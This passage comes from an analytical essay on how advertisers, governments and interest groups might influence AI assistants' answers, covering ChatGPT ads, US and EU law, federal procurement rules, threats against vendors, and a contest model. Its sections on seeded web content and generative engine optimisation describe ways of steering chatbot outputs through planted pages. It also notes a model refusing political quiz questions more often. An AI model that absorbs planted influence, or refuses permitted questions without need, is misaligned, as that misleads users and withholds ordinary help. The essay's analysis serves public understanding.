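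Keeping payment separate from answers will be harder when an assistant makes the purchase itself. OpenAI's dots, an assistant that acts without being asked and can buy things, has no ads, and the company says it doesn't use information from dots to target ads elsewhere. But in December 2026 it had not ruled ads out, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*. A user who reads an answer can skip the labelled ad below it. If the assistant orders coffee for the user, nobody reads a labelled ad, so a seller would want to pay for influence over the choice instead.

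Users of the Free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. The promise not to maximise time spent in ChatGPT matters because longer conversations create more opportunities for ads, but outsiders have no good way to check whether OpenAI keeps it.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can see whether ads are labeled and where they are placed. All 12,974 ads in Deda's sample appeared below the answer. Researchers can also find out who sees ads by creating accounts for invented people. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit with 91 such accounts, in which lower-income users were more likely to see ads.

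It is much harder to check that ads don't influence answers, even when the ads are labelled. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't tell whether a company has adjusted its answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning.

In Deda's data, the answer mentioned the advertiser in only 4.44 percent of cases and cited its website in 3.63 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that buying an ad doesn't guarantee a place in the answer. But we don't know how often the same companies would have been mentioned if they had not advertised. If that rate would have been 2 percent, the mentions would look suspicious.

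Researchers could run a better test by asking the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, then comparing the change in its mentions with the change for similar companies that don't advertise. This is feasible, since they would need about 6,700 independent answers from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in mentions from 4 to 5 percent. They could also compare the Free plan with an ad-free plan that uses the same language model. That would reveal an instruction OpenAI gave only to the free version, but not a bias from training, which would affect both. Neither test would detect a general tilt towards buying things, and counting mentions would miss a change in tone.

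Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that DoubleVerify and IAS, which specialise in checking ads, are running pilots to help keep ads away from unsuitable conversations. This protects advertisers' reputations, but users would benefit more from an auditor who could inspect the system instructions, the training objectives and the criteria for releasing a new model.

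OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as views, clicks and sales, and doesn't plan to show them the questions that triggered their ads. This protects privacy and makes a secret deal harder to enforce, since a sponsor that can't see the answers can't easily base its payments on them. A sponsor could still test ChatGPT by asking it questions, as any outsider can.

### Why an operator might keep its word

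OpenAI justifies advertising by arguing that far more people want to use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. By one estimate, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, only about 5 percent of users were paying in early 2025. Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's efforts to earn money from ChatGPT, says the company puts user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers third. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, he adds that it has refused some requests from its advertising partners. OpenAI also reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but its announcement did not include the data.

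OpenAI also has a financial incentive to be careful about selling influence over ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users when its ads were earning $1 billion a year, so ads brought in at most about $1 per user per year. A Plus subscription costs $240 a year. If selling influence doubled ad revenue but led more than one user in 240 to cancel a Plus subscription, OpenAI would lose money. This calculation is rough, and the incentive weakens as ad revenue per user grows. If ads earned $20 per user per year, doubling that revenue would be worthwhile unless at least one user in 12 cancelled.

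A company that breaks its promise can also lose users to competitors. In its Super Bowl commercials in February, Anthropic made fun of chatbots that interrupt personal advice with ads. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000, and its daily users increased by 11 percent after the game. Some of this growth would probably have followed any Super Bowl commercial, but it suggests that having no ads can attract users, and a scandal over hidden payments would give rivals a stronger message.

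Critics doubt that these incentives will last. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, compares the first ads with the modest beginnings of advertising at Google and Facebook, and notes that OpenAI promised independent answers but reserved the right to add new formats and ways for businesses to interact with users. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that Altman has already changed his position once and that Anthropic could do the same once it has enough users. The record so far partly supports this criticism, since OpenAI has relaxed its rules about ads within a year, but there is no public evidence that it has broken its rule about answers.

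### American law

A public promise also creates legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In a 2015 policy statement, the FTC applied this standard to ads that look like something else, such as news articles. Under its Endorsement Guides, people who recommend a product should disclose any connection to the seller that their audience wouldn't expect and would care about. FTC staff wrote in 2023 that chatbots should clearly distinguish paid from unpaid content.

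An assistant that presented a paid recommendation as impartial would probably violate these rules. But under the rules, an operator could still sell places in its answers if it disclosed the payments clearly enough.

An operator that has promised independent answers has less freedom than one that has not. "Ads do not influence the answers" is a factual claim about a product, and it is deceptive if it is false and matters to users. If a company chose a language model because it brought in more ad revenue, no sponsor would have paid for a particular answer and there might be no connection to a seller to disclose, but the promise would still be false.

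The FTC can demand internal documents, so it could examine evidence that outside researchers can't see. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. It can order the company to stop, then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act. There seems to be no decided case yet about paid recommendations from an AI assistant, so it is uncertain how courts would apply these rules.

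### European law

Since 2022, the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned search results that don't clearly disclose ads or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The ban is on the directive's list of practices that are always illegal, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so the rule could cover a recommendation in a chatbot's prose.

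The rule also covers indirect payments, such as a higher commission in return for a better position, but not ordinary listing fees. A ranking based partly on whether a merchant uses the operator's checkout could be borderline, since merchants may use the checkout for other reasons. It is also unclear which questions count as a search. "Which vacuum cleaner should I buy?" probably does, but "How do I clean a carpet?" may not, even if the answer recommends a vacuum cleaner.

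The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad, name the company it promotes and whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. It also bars them from targeting ads with profiles based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit this definition.

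ChatGPT's web search is more like a search engine, which the act treats separately. The European Commission can designate a search engine as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The search engine must then assess the risks it creates for society, pay for a yearly independent audit and keep a public archive of its ads. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search for the six months to September 2025.

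The act doesn't require answers to be independent of advertising, but the archive could help researchers test whether they are. It has to record who paid for each ad and when the ad ran, which researchers would need to know to compare answers before and after a company started advertising.

Paid political messages have their own regulation, which has applied since October 2025. It covers messages on behalf of parties and candidates, and paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law. Each message must carry a label that names the sponsor, and the public must be able to find out how much the sponsor paid. If a steel association paid an operator to have its assistant argue for a tariff, the assistant's answer would probably count as a political ad, even if it mentioned no politician. OpenAI currently accepts no political advertising in ChatGPT, so an interest group that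 wants to influence ChatGPT's answers has to find another way.

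## Interest groups and governments: contracts, pressure and seeded content

An interest group or a government that can't buy political ads has three other ways to influence an assistant's answers. A large customer can make its contract depend on how the assistant behaves. A party with power over the operator can threaten it with a loss. And anyone can publish material for assistants to find or learn from, without dealing with the operator. The menu auction model fits contracts well, and it fits threats with one change. Planted content needs a different model, because none of the money spent on it goes to the operator.

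### Federal contracts and "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order's only example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it treats as including ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

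In the menu-auction model, the government is a principal whose contribution schedule has two entries. It pays a vendor whose AI model complies. If the AI model doesn't comply and the vendor fails to fix it within a reasonable time, the government ends the contract and makes the vendor cover the cost of removing it.

In its guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office told agencies to make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. At a minimum, a vendor has to supply only its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guides for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the system instructions, the results of bias tests and details of any changes the vendor made to satisfy another government. The guidance exempts national security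 systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and let the government test for bias with benchmarks it didn't have to disclose. It also asked vendors about known biases from advertising, endorsements or corrupt interests, so the government, itself a principal, was asking what influence other principals had bought. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a second draft in June prohibited ideological bias from training data, fine-tuning or system instructions.

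The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and requires much less. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause caps a vendor's liability for removal costs at 25 percent of the affected order. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, and the president's order still applies.

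In a menu auction, the agent knows what each principal will pay for each decision, but a vendor can't know in advance what an official will call ideological. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because such criteria are contestable, the policy turns federal contracting into a way to discipline developers. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expresses a similar worry about the final clause. A vendor unsure of what is allowed may avoid more than the written terms require, which gives the government more influence than those terms alone would.

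Most of these contracts are for models that federal employees will use, and a customer may reasonably specify what it wants. The terms affect everyone else only if the vendor changes its public model to meet them. Suppose a contract is worth 10 to a vendor, a separate configuration for the government costs 1, and a change to the public model would cost 12 in lost users. The vendor will build the separate configuration. If the government insisted on changing the public model, the vendor would turn the contract down. But if users didn't notice the change and its cost fell to 4, the vendor would accept that demand, and the public would get the government's preferred answers too.

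China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". An operator that refuses loses access to the whole market, not just one customer. The American clause requires vendors to disclose whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

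### What vendors changed

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and compared the answers with earlier results. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found no meaningful move to the right among the mainstream chatbots except xAI's Grok. Grok moved clearly to the right on one quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

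Grok's shift is also poor evidence that federal money changes answers. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Elon Musk publicly objected. A new version the next day named low birth rates instead. Musk owns the company that runs Grok, so his opinion is part of the operator's own preferences, and he could act on it without a federal contract.

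The Brookings tests came before the December guidance, when vendors could only guess at the terms. A later test, *PoliticsBench* (2026), found a similar pattern. It scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok's average of about −8 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Quizzes and role-play are crude measures of political bias, and neither study tested the versions that vendors sell to the government. Still, the order seems unlikely to have moved the public models far.

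Vendors produced more evidence of neutrality. In November 2025, Anthropic published its own test of how evenly models treat opposing political views. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic also says it trained Claude not to sway users on high-stakes political questions. The Brookings researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused their quiz questions much more often than its predecessor did.

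A contract with only two entries, pass and fail, gives a vendor reason to find the cheapest way to pass, because it pays nothing for exceeding the threshold. Obtaining a favourable test result may cost less than supplying a different model. A truthful schedule would pay a little more for every improvement the government valued.

### Threats as negative payments

A contract that makes a vendor pay to remove its own model already imposes a negative payment, though the vendor agreed to it by signing. A threat imposes one without consent. The basic menu auction rules out negative payments, so a principal can withhold money but can't take any away.

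The effect of removing this rule depends on who gains the money that the operator loses. Suppose a government would gain 3 from a change in an assistant's answers that would cost the operator 5.

| What the government can do | Do the answers change? | Operator's gain | Government's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only offer money | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take up to 6 from the operator | No | −6 | 6 | 0 |
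| Impose a loss of 6 that nobody gains | Yes | −5 | 3 | −2 |

If the government can only offer money, it would have to pay at least 5 for a change to the answers that is worth 3 to it, so it makes no offer. If it can take up to 6 from the operator, it could charge only 1 in return for the change, for a total gain of 4. It does better by taking the full 6 and leaving the answers alone, which makes the operator poorer but leaves the decision the same as before. This fits Bernheim and Whinston's result that a game with a lower floor on offers is equivalent to the usual one.

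The result is different if the government can destroy the operator's business but can't collect what the operator loses. The operator then gives in, because the change costs it 5 and refusing would cost it 6. This outcome is inefficient even for the two of them, since both would prefer a deal in which the operator paid 4 to be left alone. But a company can't legally pay officials to drop a threat.

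A successful threat of this kind also requires no payment from the government, so researchers have none to find. Small campaign contributions were already poor evidence that a lobby lacked influence, and the absence of a payment here is poor evidence that the government lacks it.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a claim of deceptive business practices over particular chatbot answers, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. The companies' chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In a statement from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, Bailey said his authority to protect consumers covered the companies because they earned millions of dollars a year in the state.

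A ranking of presidents is largely a matter of opinion, so such a claim might well fail in court. But a letter is cheap to send, and the companies would have to pay lawyers even if they won. Changing the answer to one question, or refusing to answer it, could easily be cheaper.

Threats work only if the operator believes them. Carrying one out may be illegal or harm the government itself, and the government has less to gain from it once the threat has failed. The Pentagon did carry out a threat against Anthropic, though their dispute was over what Claude would do for the military, not what it told the public. Anthropic would not drop its objections to mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that an appeals court upheld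 the label in September 2026 by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

If both sides had known each other's payoffs, as the basic model assumes, the Pentagon would have had no reason to make a threat that would fail. Perhaps it underestimated how strongly the company objected, or wanted to make an example of the company for other vendors.

The courts also limit what a government can threaten. In a separate case in California, a judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court did not dispute this, but held that the supply chain risk label depended on Anthropic's conduct, not its reasons for it. An official who wants different answers therefore has a reason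 to complain about the product instead of the company's opinions.

### Content planted for assistants

Assistants learn from web text during training, and many also search the web before they answer. A party that publishes enough suitable text may therefore influence the answers without the operator's agreement. Marketing firms call the commercial version *generative engine optimisation*, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of improving a website's position in search results.

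The best-documented political contracts come from Israel, because American law requires firms to disclose their work for foreign governments. Sludge (2025) reports that Clock Tower X, a firm led by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in September 2025 for a $6 million contract. The firm promised to create websites and content to produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract's value at $46.5 million by July 2026. According to Responsible Statecraft, at least 80 percent of the content in the original contract was for young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, so not all of the money was for influencing chatbots.

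Most of the firm's websites get only a few hundred visitors a month, which suggests that people are not the intended readers. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots, and defended the work as transparent. The newspaper's article *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the firm's performance under the contract is measured by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches.

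A second American firm, Piro, runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that published more than 100 articles in its first month. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found invoices for $1 million and signs that language models had written the articles. Every page carries a notice that names Piro as the distributor, but a user who gets the same argument from a chatbot may not see it.

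It is much less clear that either campaign has changed any answers. Clock Tower X told Axios that it was "seeing success" but provided no data, and it has a reason to say so because its client is judging its performance. Drop Site reports that disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data thought the campaign was working. In one of Drop Site's examples, Perplexity answered "Yes" when asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, with a Clock Tower X website at the top of its sources. But Perplexity might have given the same answer without that website. To find out, researchers would need to compare answers with and without the planted pages.

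Experiments on generative engine optimisation allow this comparison. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) rewrote web pages and measured how prominent each became in the engine's answer. The best methods raised a page's visibility by up to 40 percent. When every page used the same method at once, pages that ranked fifth in the search results could more than double their visibility, while the top page's visibility fell by about 30 percent. Because an answer has limited space, one page's gain in prominence reduces another's.

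Estimates of how often chatbots repeat state propaganda depend heavily on the questions asked. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, and found that they repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site. They attribute such references mainly to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

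### A contest instead of an auction

In a menu auction, a losing bidder keeps its money. A government that pays for a hundred articles has spent the money whether or not an assistant ever uses them, and so has its rival. The operator collects nothing from either. Economists call this a *contest*, and the standard formula comes from Gordon Tullock, the economist who asked why there was so little money in American politics. If two parties spend x₁ and x₂, the first party's chance of winning is its share of the total:

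x₁/(x₁ + x₂).

Suppose winning is worth 8 to the first party and 2 to the second. Each keeps spending until one more dollar raises its chance of winning by just enough to be worth a dollar. For the first party, this means

8 × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1,

and for the second, 2 × x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. The solution is that the first party spends 1.28 and the second spends 0.32, so the first wins 80 percent of the time. The table compares this with a menu auction in which the operator doesn't care which of them wins.

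| | Contest | Menu auction |
|---|---|---|
| First party's chance of winning | 80% | 100% |
| First party spends | 1.28 | 2 |
| Second party spends | 0.32 | 0 |
| First party's average net gain | 5.12 | 6 |
| Second party's average net gain | 0.08 | 0 |
| Operator collects | 0 | 2 |
| Total gain | 5.20 | 8 |

The contest wastes 2.80. The two parties' spending accounts for 1.60 of this, and the other 1.20 is lost because the party with less at stake wins a fifth of the time. With more contestants, the spending can use up nearly the whole prize. Two parties that each value winning at 10 will spend 5 between them, and ten such parties will spend 9 in total. Most of the spending pays for work that only cancels out somebody else's. Calling all of it waste is a slight exaggeration, though, because part of it may be profit for public-relations firms, and some of the articles may inform people.

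The weaker party does slightly better in the contest, where it has some chance of winning, but the operator and the stronger party would both prefer the auction. An operator that refuses political money, as OpenAI does for ads in ChatGPT, therefore gives up revenue and may push interest groups towards planting content instead.

Users may still be better off with an operator that sells influence than with an unprotected contest, if the operator cares enough about them. Suppose the first party's answer is worth 5 less to users than the second party's, and the operator's welfare weight *a* is 2. In the menu auction, the second party's answer wins with a total of 12, against 8 for the first, and the second party pays nothing. In the contest, the first party still wins 80 percent of the time, because neither party takes account of users' losses.

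The formula also helps explain the findings about data voids. Suppose a party plants content on a topic where independent material already exists, and that material counts as if somebody had spent R on it. If winning is worth 8 to the party, it will spend √(8R) − R, or nothing if R is 8 or more.

| Existing material (R) | The party spends | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
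| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

Planted content should therefore have the most influence on obscure questions and the least on subjects that many independent sources cover. A newspaper that reports on a neglected topic makes it harder for a campaign to influence what assistants say about that topic, even if the newspaper's staff don't know the campaign exists.

An operator can also make planted content less likely to succeed by giving less weight to new websites with few readers, or by telling users who paid for a source. It earns nothing from planted content and could lose users who notice it, so it has more reason to resist than it would if the same government were a customer. But a single planted website can reach every assistant that searches the web. Someone who checks one assistant's answer against another's may find that they agree because both used the same page.
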